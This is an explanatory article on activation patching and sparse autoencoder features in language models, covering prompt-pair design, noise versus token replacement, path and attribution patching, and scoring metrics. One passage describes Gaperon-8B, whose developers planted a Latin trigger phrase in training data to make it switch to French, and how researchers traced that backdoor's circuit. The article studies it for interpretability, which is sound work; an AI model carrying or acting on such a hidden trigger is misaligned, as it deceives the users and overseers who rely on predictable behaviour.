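# Activation patching in model activations and sparse autoencoder features: method, baselines and calibration

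## Activations, features and interventions: the background

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. An experimenter runs a language model on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, copies some of the numbers the model computes on the donor into its run on the recipient, and measures how the recipient's output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor and "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient. If copying one component's output makes the model answer "Paris" for the Colosseum, that component probably matters for producing the answer.

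Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that people can follow. At first, researchers copied whole activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at one place for one token. Since 2023, they have also copied single features, which a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), extracts from an activation. Copying single features could give results that people can name, but it also gives experimenters many more things to try, which raises the chance of finding an effect by luck.

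### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer l as

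hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention part and m that of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The running sum h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers take their input from it and add their output back. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer actively deletes it.

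Only attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, which copy information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of the current one, while the MLP works on one token at a time. Information the model computes about the Eiffel Tower at the token "Tower" can therefore reach the final token "in" only through attention heads. For this reason, patching experiments specify a position as well as a component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

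After the last layer the model normalises the final token's vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. In logarithms,

log p(A) = logit(A) − log Σ exp(logits)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token. This term cancels when we subtract the log-probability of a rival answer B from that of answer A, so the logit difference, logit(A) − logit(B), equals the log of the odds of A against B, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

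In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2 small's logit differences and probabilities on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent, because the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name.

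### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

Recording activations over enough inputs will turn up some that correlate with the answer. The traditional way to find them is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from an activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about that property, but not whether later layers use it.

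*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another holds k, and a third computes the full sum. The output weights are 1 for the full sum and 0 for the other two. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit could hold any number without changing the output.

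A probe can also find information in a trained model's activations that the model does not use for its predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted probes to BERT, an older Google language model, and then deleted the directions the probes relied on from its activations. A probe predicted whether a word ended a phrase with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Deleting that information just before the word-prediction step raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.32 per cent. They suspect that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses this information elsewhere in the network.

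Observing a model's activations can fail to determine what an edit to them would do, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) states the general reason as a theorem. Let F be the function that takes an activation to the model's output. Recordings show F only at the activations that the recorded prompts produce. Suppose a second function agrees with F on every recorded activation but slopes differently along a direction in which the recordings never vary. Every correlation, probe and significance test computed from the recordings is identical for the two functions, but an edit along that direction changes their outputs by different amounts. This matters in practice because, in the small groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues evaluated, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions the recordings covered.

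Intervening shows how an internal value affects a model's output, because the experimenter changes the value and observes the result. Language models are unusually well suited to this. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers can run a model twice on the same sentence with a single internal value changed, whereas a drug trial can never show what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug. The experimenter must still choose a replacement value. Setting a component to zero is the crudest form of ablation (removing a component, or fixing it at a set value), and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value that zeroing removes. Patching inserts a value that the model computed on another input.

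### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons, each a single number inside an MLP, are the obvious units to intervene on, but they seldom stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An experimenter who swaps this neuron's value may change how the model handles any of these, and cannot tell which one mattered.

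Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a particular combination of neurons). The directions must then overlap. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present on any one token, because the overlapping directions then rarely interfere with each other.

If that is right, one might recover the directions by looking for a large dictionary of them from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder does this with two small maps. The encoder takes an activation h to a code z, a list with one non-negative strength for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero:

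z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Here W and c are learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder D is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Multiplying it by the code and adding the offset gives the reconstruction b + Dz, and so

h = b + Dz + e

where e, the error term, is whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. The equation is always true, since e is by definition the remainder. How much of the model's behaviour sits in e is an empirical matter, and anyone who patches features must decide whether to keep it.

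Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average:

‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises total feature strength, with λ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and the activation is (3.1, 3.9). Using the first two directions with strengths 3.1 and 3.9 reconstructs the activation perfectly at a total strength of 7. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone with strength 5 gives (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). With λ at 0.1, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.70 and the imperfect one 0.52, so training deliberately accepts a small error to use one feature instead of two.

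Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Experimenters can now often download a trained SAE instead of training their own. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly.

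A sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't refer to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that a feature, like an activation, can carry information that the model doesn't use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 of the two-name sentences and found a feature that was on average about 56 times as strong on the failures as on the successes. Its published label was "cryptographic keys". It fired when the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. Zeroing the feature, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi had at first taken to be the cause of the failures, lowered the number of correct answers on those sentences from three (6.7 per cent) to two (4.4 per cent).

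Guo and colleagues give an example of a misleading feature ranking. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a statistical search ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests on four model-SAE pairs gave similar results. On new prompts, ablating features chosen by their estimated effect on the output had a larger effect than ablating features chosen by correlation.

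### Where patching came from

Activation patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a method used in medical statistics to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the textbook example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin itself affects the outcome. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model's probability ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1. They measured the indirect effect of a single neuron using what is now called activation patching, keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

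Geiger and colleagues called the same swap an interchange intervention and used it to test whether a network implements a specific algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the value at that location with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A later formal treatment, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), extends the definition to nested swaps, in which the inserted value comes from a run that also contains a swap.

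Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Wang and colleagues patched along chosen paths between components and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that is largely responsible for picking "Mary" over "John". Zhang and Nanda treat activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as names for one technique, and the literature still uses all three.

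After the SAE papers of 2023, extending activation patching to features was a small step. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the definition of an indirect effect from Vig and colleagues, and applies it to SAE features following later work by Marks and colleagues on feature circuits.

### The calibration problem

Each of these experiments produces a number. For example, swapping ten features might move the logit difference by 1.5. That number means little on its own, because a network's parts are connected, and damaging or replacing almost any of them may change the output somewhat.

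Elazar and colleagues controlled for this difficulty early on by also deleting an equal number of random directions for each property. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, deleting the information about grammatical dependencies cut its accuracy from 56.98 per cent to 4.67. This drop doesn't show that BERT depends on that information, because deleting random directions also left 4.67 per cent. The procedure had removed 820 directions from a vector of 768 numbers, which left nothing in either case. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the targeted deletion lowered accuracy by about 24 points and the random one by about 2, so the conclusion that BERT depends on the deleted information holds there.

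Interpreting a patch's effect requires knowing how much a comparable change would have done, and in what respect the two changes are comparable. Matching the number of components changed is only one option. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that a patch with a larger effect on the answer may simply be a larger patch. Most SAE features are zero on any given token, and replacing a zero with a zero does nothing, so random features drawn from the whole dictionary would be a very weak baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead draws its random comparison sets from active features and averages over three such sets.

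## Choosing a pair of inputs and running the patch

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. With "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor and "The Colosseum is in" as the recipient, they go as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor and store its activations. The model should predict "Paris".
2. Run the model on the recipient without changing anything, and record the output. The model should predict "Rome".
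3. Run the model on the recipient again, but overwrite one activation with the stored donor value, for example the output of the layer-15 MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The third run is identical to the second up to the overwritten site. The model then computes the later layers from the altered value, so the measured effect includes any changes this causes in those layers.

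The experimenter repeats the third run for every site of interest. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair, and testing each head separately at each of ten tokens takes 1,440. The usual result is a grid of effects averaged over many pairs, with layers along one side and heads or tokens along the other. The experimenter can also copy Colosseum values into the Eiffel Tower run, but this tests something different and may pick out different components.

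### The pair defines the question

Overwriting an activation is equivalent to adding the donor's value minus the recipient's. If a component computes the same value on both inputs, the patch does nothing, even if the model depends heavily on that component. Both example prompts are in English and name a landmark whose location the model must give. The model needs all of this information to answer "Rome", but patching between these prompts can't show where it computes any of it.

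The choice of prompt pair determines what activation patching traces. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare several pairs. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces how the model handles the language of the prompt. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model looks up.

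They do the same for the two-name sentences, starting from "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary":

| Names in the second input | What differs, and so what a patch can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
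| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these together |

The choice of which tokens to change can affect which components an experiment finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the third name, patching missed at least two of the three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, most of their metrics found all three name movers but none of the heads that keep them from copying the wrong name. Each experiment alone gives a correct but incomplete picture of the mechanism, so Zhang and Nanda recommend repeating the experiment with different tokens changed where the task allows it.

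A counting task also offers a choice of what to change in the prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with three alternatives, which change the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. All three change the correct answer, but only the third can reveal both the components that handle the word and those that handle the letter in one experiment, and it can't distinguish between them.

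In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so a result about one dataset need not carry over to another. The same caution applies to benchmarks such as MIB, which supply fixed pairs.

A second donor can also serve as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches attention heads from a matched donor, then from one that follows the same rule but uses entirely different tokens. If the second patch also works, the heads must carry information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

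### Making the pair usable

A patch normally copies a value to the same position in the other run, so the two inputs need the same number of tokens. Whether a prompt about the Eiffel Tower lines up with one about the Colosseum depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the names. If the donor is one token longer, its stored value for "is" is copied onto the recipient's "in", and the result mixes the effect of the landmark with the effect of the shift. Zhang and Nanda therefore matched lengths under GPT-2's tokenizer, which produced some unusual pairs. For example, their dataset pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", at 11 tokens each.

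The simplest way to handle pairs of unequal length is to exclude them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tests how models cope with damaged prompts, and patches only the kinds of damage that keep the token count the same, which are replaced words and misspellings. Its patching results therefore don't cover dropped or inserted words. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, cuts the donor's activations to the recipient's length and copies them position by position. This always runs, but one extra token near the start misaligns every token after it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses prompts of different lengths and counts positions from the start of the model's response, which works when the patched tokens are all in the response.

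Answers cause a similar problem. The logit difference compares two entries in the vocabulary, so it is simplest to use when "Paris" and "Rome" are each a single token. Scoring only the first token of a longer answer can fail badly with numbers, since 140 and 190 may share it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values off bar charts, scores the whole answer instead:

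S(a) = Σ log p(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

For each of the two candidate answers, the experimenters add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. They then take the difference between the two sums.

Finally, the model has to get both inputs right. If it doesn't place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the donor run has no right answer to copy, and if it doesn't place the Colosseum in Rome, a move away from "Rome" means little. Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts for their arithmetic experiments and discarded those where the model's top answer was wrong. For their fact pairs, they report that GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0 per cent, with an average logit difference of 6.85. The model can still get individual pairs wrong when the averages are this high, so checking each pair is safer. The results then describe only inputs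 the model can handle.

### Noise or a similar token

There are two common ways to make the recipient. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. Noising keeps the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" but adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues used this method for causal tracing. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt and never changes the length. However, a noised prompt has no right answer of its own, so the experimenter has to take a rival answer from another source to compute a logit difference.

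Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, adding noise and replacing tokens, on the same tasks. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL, and each prompt served in turn as donor and recipient. They patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at once, at the last token of the subject, and moved this window through the model. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak was barely visible with replaced tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced tokens.

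They then looked for the attention heads behind the two-name task in GPT-2 small, using 500 sentences. They altered the third name, either by swapping it for the other name or by adding noise, and patched one head at a time at all positions. A head counted as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. These are the heads they detected, written as layer and head number, both counted from zero:

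| Recipient | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
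| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Head 0.10 is the strangest entry. On ordinary sentences, it attends from the second "John" to the first and marks the name as repeated, which should help the model. With noise, it appeared to do harm. Zhang and Nanda plotted its attention and found that it had largely stopped attending to the first "John", presumably because a head in the first layer reads the noised embeddings directly.

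Noise also disturbed the name movers at the other end of the network. On normal sentences they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing the third name switched the roles of the two names, but noise left the attention split, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that control the name movers recovered the whole logit difference under replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise pushes the model off its normal inputs and breaks mechanisms unrelated to the missing information.

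Noise doesn't always give sharper peaks than token replacement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, replacement found heads that matched earlier studies, while noise gave a scattered set with little overlap. This comparison slightly favours replacement because the earlier studies also replaced tokens. The attention patterns are better evidence because they show directly that a known mechanism stopped working.

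The choice of metric also affected the results. Head 11.10 was not detected by probability because, after replacement, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither harmful head was detectable by probability, although both were still detectable by logit difference. In factual recall, the last token of the subject also looked more important when measured by probability. With replaced tokens, its total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had a larger effect than the middle tokens by probability but a smaller one by logit difference.

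Based on these results, they recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no similar token of the right length exists. They also prefer the logit difference to probability, partly because a head that raises every name's logit equally doesn't affect it, and they consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in a larger model, Gaperon-8B, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model's developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase in its training data, and the phrase makes it switch from English to French. The donor contained the phrase. For the recipient, the researchers replaced the phrase's embeddings either with noise or with those of common English words such as "the" and "of". With noise, the model produced broken text, including repeated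 characters and HTML tags, in six of ten test cases. On 30 prompts, restoring the last token's residual stream at layer 7, 15 or 31 recovered the same share of the effect with both methods, to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, the patch recovered 1 per cent with noise and 47 per cent with common words.

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to read the other trigger tokens after the patch and get no useful information if those tokens are noise. They conclude that their overall account of the circuit holds under both methods. The 47 per cent recovery at layer 3 fits that conclusion less well, because it suggests that much of the signal arrives before layers 4 and 5, where they had placed the midpoint of its arrival.

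Researchers have mostly followed Zhang and Nanda's advice to avoid noise. Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that noise had fallen out of favour, and that the model can recover the right answer if the noise is even slightly too weak. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also prefers values from other inputs, because patching them in removes only what varies between inputs and leaves general processing such as grammar intact. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid noise and swaps in the most closely related token instead. But some papers still use noise at three standard deviations. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to subject names, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) to long passages describing an analyst, averaging over ten draws. Noise is an understandable choice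 for such passages because they have no obvious counterpart of equal length, but averaging over draws doesn't bring the model back to normal inputs.

Researchers can check whether a patch pushes activations outside their usual range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. This is only limited reassurance, because activations from unrelated trials in that model already had similarities of 0.997 or more. A shared component dominates the activations, so the check could easily miss an abnormal value in a direction that matters.

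### Choosing the site

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large sites first, then smaller ones. The largest is the whole residual stream at one layer and one token. For the Eiffel Tower pair, the results of these patches are predictable at both ends of the model. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the landmark's tokens, so only a patch there can have an effect. After the last layer, only the final token's vector determines the next word, so patching it fully reproduces the donor's answer. Patching the layers in between shows where in the model the information moves from the landmark's tokens to the final token.

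A residual-stream patch shows where the information is at that point in the computation, but not which component put it there. To find the component, the experimenter patches the outputs of individual attention layers and MLPs, then of individual heads, neurons or SAE features. Patching a small site usually has a small effect. In Gaperon-8B, no single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3 per cent of the trigger's effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

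Experimenters may be tempted to patch several layers at once when effects are weak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching neighbouring layers jointly with the sum of the layers' separate effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The single-layer plot had only a weak peak, at layer 15. A joint patch may show that layers work together, but it also stops the recipient's own information from re-entering within the window, which a single-layer patch can't do. Either way, the result measures the effect of the whole window, so a high peak in the middle doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

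Papers differ in how many layers they patch at once. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports results for single layers and for windows of two and four layers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, divide Llama-3.1-8B into four blocks, average the donor's activations across the layers of a block, and insert that average at every layer in it. They do this to get enough cases in which the output changes to train models to predict the outcome of a patch. This would be a poor way to locate anything precisely, and the donor run never produced the inserted average at any layer.

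Patching a precise site doesn't identify how its effect reaches the output. A head might affect the final prediction directly or by changing what a later head does. Path patching separates these cases by changing the value along one route only. In Wang and colleagues' version, the experimenter runs the model on the recipient input with one head's output taken from the donor and every other head held at its original value. This gives the value that a chosen later component would have computed if only that head had changed. The experimenter then runs the model on the recipient input again, inserting this value at the later component and letting everything else run normally. The procedure excludes routes through other heads but includes routes through MLPs, because the model recomputes the MLPs.

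Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise this to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Path patching treats the four as separate inputs and can give any of them the donor's value. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it, with a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 2. The unpatched output is 3² + 3 = 12. An ordinary patch of f₀ raises its output from 2 to 4 on both paths, which gives 5² + 5 = 30, a change of 18. Patching only the path from f₀ through f₁ gives 5² + 3 = 28, and patching only the direct path from f₀ to the output gives 3² + 5 = 14. So f₁ accounts for 16 of the 18, and the direct path accounts for the other 2.

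Researchers used the method to test a standard explanation of how models continue repeated text. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", a model predicts "bad". In the standard account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction" head uses the mark to find what followed "so" last time. In a two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that look at the same few tokens raised this to 48.6 per cent. The standard account is therefore partly right, but more than half of the effect goes through paths outside even the expanded version.

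### Screening many sites with gradients

Each patched run tests one site, which becomes impractical when the sites are small and numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron sites. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients. For a score M, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

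effect ≈ (a_donor − a_recipient) · ∂M/∂a

where the gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the recipient's run. In other words, it assumes that the score changes along a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other.

That assumption fails where the model's response is strongly curved. For example, if a head gives 0.999 of its attention to one token and the donor's value would lower that token's pre-softmax score by 10, the real attention weight falls to about 0.04. But the curve is almost flat at 0.999, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.01, and the estimate misses an important site. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that. They also found sites whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make the estimate far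 too small.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching against real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of real effects. In GPT-2 small, one head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by real patches and 27th by attribution patching. They propose a reliability score, calculated by dividing the estimated curvature along the patch by the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, the score caught 89 per cent of the large errors but flagged 40 per cent of all components. Correcting for curvature usually helps, but on the two-name task in that model, a one-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while a five-step correction lowered it to 18 per cent.

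A few real patches can improve the other estimates too. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They run real patches on a small representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining computing time to run real patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates.

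Attribution patching is therefore a good way to shortlist sites, which the experimenter then checks with real patches. These checks remove false positives from the shortlist, but they don't find important sites that it left out. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining sites and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

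## Scoring a patch and reading the score

A patched run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The experimenter has to reduce these to one number that measures how far the patch moved the output from the recipient's answer towards the donor's. There are four common ways to do this, and they can give quite different impressions of the same patch.

### The four scores

In this example, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the donor, the Colosseum prompt is the recipient, and P is a run's next-token distribution.

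| Score | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Probability | P_patched(Paris) − P_recipient(Paris) |
| Log-probability | log P_patched(Paris) − log P_recipient(Paris) |
| Logit difference | LD_patched − LD_recipient, where LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) |
| KL divergence | D(P_donor ‖ P_recipient) − D(P_donor ‖ P_patched) |

The KL divergence compares whole distributions:

D(P_donor ‖ P) = Σ P_donor(t) · log [P_donor(t) / P(t)]

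The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The effect is therefore how much closer the patch brings the recipient's output to the donor's. Some experimenters also use KL divergence to measure how large a patch is.

When an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, as in the bar-chart experiments. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes the end-of-sequence token in this sum, so the score also depends on whether the model stops after the answer. Other tasks have several right answers. For a task where any later year correctly completes a span of years, *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums the probabilities of all later years and subtracts those of all other years.

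### Normalising the score

A change of 3 in the logit difference may be large for one pair of prompts and small for another. Experimenters therefore often divide it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalised score = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the donor, −2 for the recipient and 1 after patching. The normalised score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch left the recipient's logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means the patch moved it to the donor's value.

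The same formula works for the other scores, but the results differ. As a made-up example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Rome" and one other token, with logits of (3, 0, 0) for the donor, (0, 2, 0) for the recipient and (2, 1, 0) after patching:

| Score | Recipient | Patched | Donor | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.107 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.70 |
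| Log-probability of "Paris" | −2.24 | −0.41 | −0.09 | 0.85 |
| KL divergence from the donor | 1.78 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.90 |

A claim that a patch "recovers 90 per cent of the effect" therefore means little unless it names the score.

Normalised scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so they are not true percentages. A patch that moves the output away from the donor's answer scores below 0, and one that overshoots the donor scores above 1. Averaging the scores across pairs can also mislead when the gap between a pair's two unpatched runs is small. If the gaps for two pairs are 5 and 0.1, and the patch moves the outputs by 3 and 0.3, the scores are 0.6 and 3, which average 1.8. Dividing the average movement by the average gap gives a more sensible 0.65. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* averages this way, although its denominator is the gain from a large reference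 patch instead of the donor's own run.

Papers also use different denominators when scoring a patch. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the decrease in logit difference as a fraction of the recipient's original logit difference. On that scale, a patch that reduces the logit difference from 3.5 to 0 scores 100 per cent. If the donor's logit difference is −3.5, the same patch has a normalised score of 0.5.

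### What each score can miss

Probability is the easiest score to understand, but it can hide an effect. If only two answers are possible, the probability of "Paris" is 1 / (1 + e^−LD), where LD is the logit difference, and raising LD by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This moves a probability of 0.01 to about 0.027 (1.7 percentage points), one of 0.5 to about 0.73 (23 points), and one of 0.99 to about 0.996 (0.6 points). This dependence on the starting probability is why Zhang and Nanda's probability scores missed heads that the logit difference detected.

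Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is linear in the final residual stream, apart from the last normalisation. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do.

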